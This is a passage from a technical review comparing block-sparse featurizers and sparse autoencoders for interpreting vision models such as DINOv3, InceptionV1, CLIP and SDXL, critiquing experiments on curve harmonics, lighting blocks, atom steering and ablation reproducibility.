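In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) measured how well a single block can reconstruct what distinguishes an object from the rest of the image in DINOv3. They computed this difference by subtracting the average token in the rest of the image from the average token on the object. With a vanilla BSF of 4,096 twelve-dimensional blocks, the best block for a category reconstructed 21% of the difference on average, although the BSF as a whole explained 80% of the variance in the activations.

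A low share in one block does not necessarily count against block-sparse models, since DINOv3 might represent a dog as a sum of fur, ears and legs, each with its own block. When Chang and Krutsylo added training losses based on object outlines, the share in one block doubled to 43%, while the explained variance fell only from 80% to 77%. Very different arrangements of the same information therefore fit about equally well, and minimizing the error does not by itself favour the one that puts an object in one block. SAEs have the same problem when different dictionaries fit the same activations.

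Both BSFs in this experiment also had 32 active blocks, or 384 coefficients for a token of 768 numbers. This is sparse in blocks, but it still allows half as many free coefficients as the token has numbers. Some of the BSFs in the study by Fel and colleagues used just as many coefficients.

In another test, Chang and Krutsylo used only 75 blocks and had language models judge whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block had something specific in common. For the vanilla BSF, 60% of pairs did, compared with 93% with guidance from object outlines. Seventy-five blocks are too few to cover everything DINOv3 represents without some mixing, so the 60% probably understates how coherent the blocks of a larger BSF would be.

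Counting each block as one feature can also make a BSF look sparser than it is. In the robot study, researchers redirected a robot's reach by changing features in 63 image tokens, which took about 20 blocks or 36 SAE atoms. Each block had three coefficients, for a total of about 61. The blocks reproduced 85% of the intended effect, compared with 97% for the atoms. At two other points in the model, the BSF did slightly better than the SAE.

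### Subspace-aware autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi arrived at nearly the same design independently. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) also keeps the blocks with the longest codes, and adds a penalty on the dimensions each block uses. They also proved how badly single directions can do. If a feature fills part of a $q$-dimensional subspace at a fixed length $t$ and only $k < q$ atoms may be active for it, keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of

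$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

atoms. For a three-dimensional feature and one active atom, the exponent is 2, so halving the error takes four times as many atoms. With three active atoms, three are enough for a perfect fit. Dalili and Mahdavi also proved that an L1 penalty favours extra atoms even then, as it did for the circle, though the proof does not cover TopK.

SASA penalizes the nuclear norm of each block's reconstruction map, which is the sum of the map's singular values. On the artificial data, this penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9. The penalty therefore helps with varying dimensions but doesn't solve the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks in a BSF, which failed with all four selection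 rules they tested. The plain rule tended to select large blocks because their codes are longer, and dividing by the expected length made it select small blocks too often.

The SASA comparison has one advantage over the DINOv3 comparison, because Dalili and Mahdavi matched the number of coefficients. On GPT-2, a small language model, they compared SASA, using 4,096 blocks of six atoms and 20 active blocks, with SAEs that had the same number of atoms (24,576) and 120 active atoms. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

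| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Performance kept when running on reconstructions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Absorption, families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member (such as which weekday) | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Blocks kept related things together much better, but they reconstructed the activations less well and were harder to describe in words. Performance fell by 1.3%, compared with 0.3% for the best SAE. This trade-off would be expected when the number of coefficients is equal, since an SAE can combine any atoms while a block has to use its own. Dalili and Mahdavi tested only language models. The same comparison on DINOv3 would show whether blocks also reduce absorption in vision, and how much worse they fit the activations.

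## Experiments that control the image or change the activations

When researchers rotate a curve in small steps, or move the sun around a rendered object, they know exactly what changed in the image and can check how the activations change with it. Such experiments show that InceptionV1 encodes the orientation of a curve smoothly, and that a single block can cover every orientation. DINOv3 probably encodes lighting in a similar way. But a network may encode a property that its later layers never use, and testing whether they use it requires changing the activations. Removing or boosting SAE atoms changes the output of vision transformers, sometimes substantially. Fel and colleagues, who found the blocks for curves and lighting, did not test those blocks this way.

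### Three views of curves in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) measured how the curve-detecting neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 respond to synthetic curves at different angles, and found that each neuron prefers a narrow range of orientations. Rotating a curve by 180 degrees turns an arch into a bowl, so the orientations run from 0 to 360 degrees. Together, the neurons cover this range coarsely, with gaps.

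In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used SAEs to find atoms that fill most of the gaps. Each atom again covers a narrow range, as expected from an SAE that tiles a curved feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows the same kind of tuning curves outside convolutional networks, for SAE atoms in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each atom prefers one angle, and together the atoms span the full circle.

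In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on InceptionV1, and one block stayed active at every orientation. They conclude that the many separate curve atoms are an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network. This is plausible for the number of atoms, which depends on dictionary size. It is less convincing for the neurons, because InceptionV1 applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, and the neurons are narrowly tuned.

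The comparison between neurons, atoms and the block consists of tuning curves plotted side by side. A block with 16 coefficients should cover more orientations than an atom with one. A fairer comparison would take 16 SAE atoms and measure how much of the layer's response to the curves they reconstruct.

### Harmonics of the curve block

As the angle $\theta$ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, the block's contribution $m(\theta)$ moves through the 16-dimensional subspace and returns to where it started. Fel and colleagues split this loop into Fourier harmonics:

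$$m(\theta) = \bar m + \sum_{\omega \geq 1} \big( p_\omega \cos \omega\theta + q_\omega \sin \omega\theta \big).$$

For each $\omega$, the vectors $p_\omega$ and $q_\omega$ span a plane, and the contribution goes around in that plane $\omega$ times during one full turn of the curve. The first harmonic has a different value at every orientation. The second repeats every 180 degrees and the third every 120 degrees.

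The harmonics might have been an artifact of Fourier analysis, which can break down any signal into harmonics, including noise. As a control, Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, drawn independently at each of 1,800 orientations. They then passed this input through the same block.

| Share of variance | $\omega=1$ | $\omega=2$ | $\omega=3$ | $\omega=4$ |
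|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Block's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control: first harmonic only | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

In the control with noise, about 34% of the output variance is noise, spread over 900 harmonics, or about 0.04% per harmonic. The real second and third harmonics are 470 and 314 times larger than that, so they don't come from noise.

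However, this control is too easy to beat, because any smooth response has most of its variance in the lowest harmonics. A network will respond almost identically to two nearly identical images whose orientations differ by only 0.2 degrees, while independent noise changes abruptly between them.

Narrowly tuned neurons are a better baseline. Suppose neuron $j$ responds most strongly at angle $\theta_j$, and its response falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ radians. Each neuron has its own axis, so the variance in harmonic $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{-s^2\omega^2}$, whatever the preferred angles are. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the first four harmonics hold 43%, 30%, 16% and 7% of the variance, which is close to the shares measured in the input to the block.

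The harmonics are therefore real, but curve neurons of the kind that Cammarata and colleagues described may be enough to produce them. If so, the harmonics and the tuned neurons are two descriptions of the same responses. Fel and colleagues emphasize the first three harmonics, which account for 89% of the variance in the block's contribution, but the fourth is more than half as large as the third, so there is no natural cut-off after the third.

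The variance shares also don't show whether the loop is curved or made of straight pieces, because even a path around a square at constant speed has 98.6% of its variance in the first harmonic. Checking whether the loop's local direction changes steadily or in jumps would be more informative, and measurements at 1,800 orientations should be fine enough for this.

### Neurons that repeat every 180 degrees

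Some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the neurons' dependence on the second harmonic. That dependence follows almost automatically from the symmetry, because a response that repeats every 180 degrees can contain only even harmonics. A neuron that responds this way and depends linearly on the block therefore cannot depend on the first or third harmonic, and the second is the largest of those that remain.

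They did not test these neurons separately, and the neurons may explain the second harmonic rather than the reverse. If the neurons belong to the layer on which the BSF was trained, their responses are part of the activations, and the second harmonic comes partly from them. It isn't clear which layer the neurons are in, because the paper and the accompanying post by Fel and colleagues cite different articles for the observation. If they are in a later layer, removing the second harmonic from the block could test the explanation. If the explanation is right, this should silence the neurons, while ordinary curve detectors in that layer should keep most of their response.

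### Lighting in DINOv3

To study lighting, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun around each one at several heights. They passed the images through DINOv3 and ranked the three-dimensional blocks of a Grassmannian BSF by how closely each block's contribution varied with the lighting across the series.

The length of one block's code rose and fell with the amount of sunlight reaching the object, at every height of the sun. Another block tracked the volume of cast shadow. Both were active on all twelve object models, so they don't depend on one particular shape. A patch's position within the sunlight block also reflected how brightly lit the patch was.

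Fel and colleagues chose the blocks using the same images on which they show the match, and they plot the curves without reporting a correlation. The same block has to work for twelve models and several heights of the sun, which makes the match much stronger evidence than it would be for one model and one height. With only one of each, a close match could easily arise by chance. If each block's response to one circuit of the sun were a random mixture of two harmonics, described by four numbers, the best of 10,000 blocks would match a brightness curve of the same kind with a correlation of about 0.997. Choosing the blocks on six models and testing them on the other six would remove most of the remaining doubt.

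A block whose code varies with the amount of sunlight may also be responding to the brightness of the pixels. Rendering the 3D models in lighter and darker colours under a fixed sun would distinguish the two. If the block represents lighting, its code should hardly change as the colours do.

The experiment is also weak evidence that blocks describe the representation better than single directions do. Fel and colleagues say that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity, but they report no SAE results on these images. The amount of sunlight is a single number, which the block represents mainly through the length of its code. One SAE atom could represent it through its coefficient. The direction of the sun would be a better test, because it varies around a circle and needs at least two dimensions.

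### What makes an atom fire

Controlled changes to an image can also show which part of it an atom depends on. An atom can be active at a patch that doesn't contain what activates it, as with the "Elsewhere" atoms. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activations of CLIP atoms back to the input patches that drive them. In one example, an atom that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed the eyes and nose of a roaring face.

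To test a method that traces an atom's activation back to the input, researchers inserted patches into images. Patches chosen by this method were better at restoring or suppressing the activation than patches where the atom was most active. Activation maps of the lighting blocks need the same caution, because a map showing that the shadow block is active on dark patches doesn't show whether the block depends on those patches alone or on their contrast with the rest of the scene.

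### Steering CLIP with single atoms

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, changed CLIP's activations directly, for thousands of atoms in turn. They set one atom's coefficient to a chosen strength in all patches, ran the rest of CLIP, and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score averages the squared changes over images and adds them up over words:

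$$S_f = \sum_{v} \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2 .$$

If steering spreads nearly all of the probability equally over $n$ words, the score is about $1/n$. An atom counted as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words.

Among 12,000 atoms sampled from a layer-11 SAE, 1,322 (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these moved nearly all the probability to a single word. An atom for dragons did this, while an atom for Apache helicopters spread the probability over related words such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Most atoms had a weak or diffuse effect.

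Joseph and colleagues also compared steering atoms with steering the original neurons, using a 25% sample of each from this layer. The SAE has 64 times as many atoms as the layer has neurons, so the samples contained about 12,000 atoms and only 192 neurons. Steering the atoms reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and steering the neurons reached about 50. The researchers take this as a clear advantage for SAEs, but the neurons reached more words per unit tested. The result shows that an SAE offers a larger choice of useful directions, but not that a typical atom is a better direction than a neuron. Steering along 12,000 random directions would show how much of this larger choice comes from testing more directions.

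Joseph and colleagues also steered at an extreme strength, raising each coefficient to 150, above which they saw no further change. They suggest that some atoms had diffuse effects because steering pushed the activations too far from normal, which would fit the limits on straight-line steering expected under several geometries. As with the pencil atom that Pach and colleagues steered, these effects are weak evidence that later layers rely on the steered directions at ordinary strengths.

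A direction can also be useful for steering even if the code it belongs to is hardly sparse. Joseph and colleagues report that their SAEs typically used 300 to 700 atoms for a patch token, in a space of 768 dimensions.

### Removing atoms for misleading cues

Setting coefficients to zero avoids extreme strengths. Joseph and colleagues used this method to remove cues that mislead CLIP, such as blond hair when it classifies faces as male or female, or a water background when it classifies birds. They selected atoms that were more active on images with the cue than on images without it, and chose the selection threshold on separate validation images. For comparison, they selected and removed original neurons in the same way. They also removed atoms that respond to written words, because writing "tiger" on a photograph can make CLIP classify it as a tiger.

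| Task | CLIP unchanged | Neurons removed, best layer | Atoms removed, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA), worst group | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Birds (Waterbirds), worst group | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Written words, RTA-100 | 66% | | 72% |
| Written words, PAINT | 63% | | 67% |
| Written words, Materzyńska and colleagues | 54% | | 79% |

The "worst group" is the combination of class and cue on which CLIP does worst. The gains for faces and birds are small. The percentages for faces are all consistent with a group of 180 images, which would make the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% only six images. For birds, accuracy stays far below the 50% that guessing would give. When Joseph and colleagues allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for birds.

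The strongest case is written words, for which Joseph and colleagues removed 495 of the SAE's 49,152 atoms in the last layer. This lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by only 0.7 percentage points and raised it on one benchmark by 25 points, so CLIP's answers depend on something these atoms carry. It is less clear that the sparse code was necessary, because removing a single direction, from the average activation for images without writing to the average for images with it, might work as well. Comparing the two removals would settle this.

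*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering the class token of a large CLIP model with an SAE trained for each dataset raised accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than with a smaller CLIP model.

Edits can also have local effects. Switching off a "sand" atom in all patches of a beach photograph changes the output of a segmentation readout on DINOv2 from sand to ground or water, and leaves other areas nearly unchanged. In CLIP, lowering a "blue feathers" atom changes the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. *Module contrib.semseg*, a guide to the code for such segmentation experiments, describes a more systematic version, which automatically finds atoms for every class and compares each class's scores before and after suppressing them. Because the sand and blue jay examples were selected, those scores would help show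 how typical the sand result is.

### Whether an ablation works with another SAE

If an atom is part of the network and not a by-product of one training run, removing its counterpart in another SAE should have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different random starting points and matched their atoms one to one by direction. Li then subtracted an atom's contribution from all tokens, ran the later layers and recorded the change $\delta$ in the output. Doing the same with the matching atom gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

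$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \leq 0.25,$$

so the difference between the two changes may be at most half as long as the original change.

| Layer | Atoms | Active per token | Pairs that pass | Passing with a weighted sum of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41.3% | 43.1% |
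| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 69.9% | 72.3% |

No pair passed when Li matched atoms to an SAE with random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches between trained SAEs. Chance therefore can't explain why many atoms are reproducible, but the share that are reproducible varies widely. In layer 11 of DINOv2, it fell from 69.9% to 40.5% when the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 6,144 atoms. This may be because a larger dictionary divides features more finely and can divide them in more ways. The SAEs for layer 6 used 552 atoms per token, so their poor result is weak evidence about SAEs whose codes are actually sparse.

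The last column of the table shows a test of whether two SAEs merely divide the same features differently. If they do, some combination of atoms in the second SAE should reproduce an atom in the first. Li fitted a weighted sum over all the atoms in the second SAE and gained only about two percentage points. The codes could still preserve the same geometry, as Bhalla and colleagues argue, because each coefficient comes from a nonlinear encoder and need not be a weighted sum of the coefficients in another SAE. But researchers can't assume that an atom missing from one SAE is spread over several of that SAE's atoms.

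Li's test measures reproducibility better than it measures use. Whether a pair passes depends almost entirely on whether the two atoms add the same vectors at the layer where Li removes them. The relative difference between those vectors is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine between their coefficients across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Requiring this to be at most 0.25 predicted the outcome correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, without running any later layers.

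The formula also shows that the test is strict. Its smallest possible value is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair needs $c\rho \geq 0.87$ to meet the limit. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.7, which Delisle and Tan counted as a close match, would fail even if they were always active together. But the test divides by the size of the effect, so an atom that changes the output by a fraction of a percent can pass as easily as one the network depends on.

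### Effects on atoms in later layers

The circuits in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provide more direct evidence that later layers use SAE atoms. Removing a circuit's atoms in one layer reduced the activity of its atoms in later layers by 54.5% in a transformer trained on labels, 54.8% in DINOv2 and 53.8% in CLIP, averaged over layers and circuit sizes. In circuits of randomly chosen atoms, the reductions were 35.6%, 33.9% and 31.1%.

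Removing almost any group of atoms disturbs the layers above, so damage is poor evidence that a particular atom matters unless it exceeds the damage from removing random atoms. The same study also measured how much of the predicted class's advantage was lost when a whole circuit was removed. The loss was over 99% for circuits of well-chosen atoms, but also 78% to 90% for random atoms and about 95% for well-chosen neurons.

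This experiment compares chosen atoms with random ones but includes no equivalent comparison for blocks. It can't show whether later layers use a group of related atoms as one multidimensional feature or respond to each atom separately.

### Moving within a block in an image generator

Fel and colleagues intervened on blocks in SDXL, a diffusion model that turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise step by step. They trained a Grassmannian BSF with 16-dimensional blocks on its activations and looked for blocks that represent recognizable things. With a prompt for a pretzel, they held the pretzel block at one value during four steps of generation, then repeated this with other values. The images showed pretzels with different twists and knots.

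In a second experiment, they fitted a Kohonen map to the activations within a block. A Kohonen map is a two-dimensional grid that bends to follow a cloud of points. They generated one image for each grid point, using prompts for a hat, a man and coffee. Neighbouring images were similar. Across the grid, the hats varied in brim angle, and the cups of coffee varied in milk pattern and spoon position. Neither axis of the grid corresponded to a single property.

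The images change with position within these blocks, which is evidence that later layers of SDXL respond to that position. But the images are chosen examples, and Fel and colleagues report no measure of their quality and no quantitative comparison with SAE directions. They say that SAE directions fail to follow the curved surface and that moving within a block's dense regions keeps the image natural. They infer the second claim from the method's design.

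The prompts and the values both make success easier. The prompt already mentions a pretzel, and the values come from activations that SDXL produces. Copying activations from other pretzel images into a random 16-dimensional subspace might also produce a variety of pretzels, so this would be a useful baseline, as would a group of 16 SAE atoms. Measuring how much each method changes the pretzel, and how much it changes the plate and table, would show whether the block isolates the concept.

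Olson and colleagues also steered diffusion models with SAE atoms, but they edited the text encoder, so their results concern how the generator represents prompts, not images.

### Interventions still missing for curves and lighting

The missing experiment for curves would leave the image unchanged and rotate only the curve's representation in the block. Rotating it by an angle $\varphi$ means rotating the plane of the first harmonic by $\varphi$, the second by $2\varphi$, and so on. If later layers get orientation from the block, their neurons should respond as if the curve in the image had turned. Moving activity from one SAE atom to its neighbour would be the equivalent test for single directions. If both edits worked equally well, the block would be a more convenient description than the individual atoms, but it would not match how the network uses the information any better.

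Lighting is harder to test because the BSF was trained on the last layer of DINOv3, so only a readout trained on the activations could use the lighting block. A depth readout would be a natural choice, since some of the atoms most important for estimating depth in DINOv2 respond to shadows. If removing the lighting block harmed depth estimates more than removing other blocks of similar strength, that would at least show that the block's information is useful.

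A block from an earlier layer would allow a test of the network itself, but *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) notes that edits to patch tokens often don't connect directly to the network's predictions. Its method first finds the patch atoms that influence a chosen atom in the class token, then combines their directions into a single edit. The same method, applied to a lighting block, could show whether the class token uses it.
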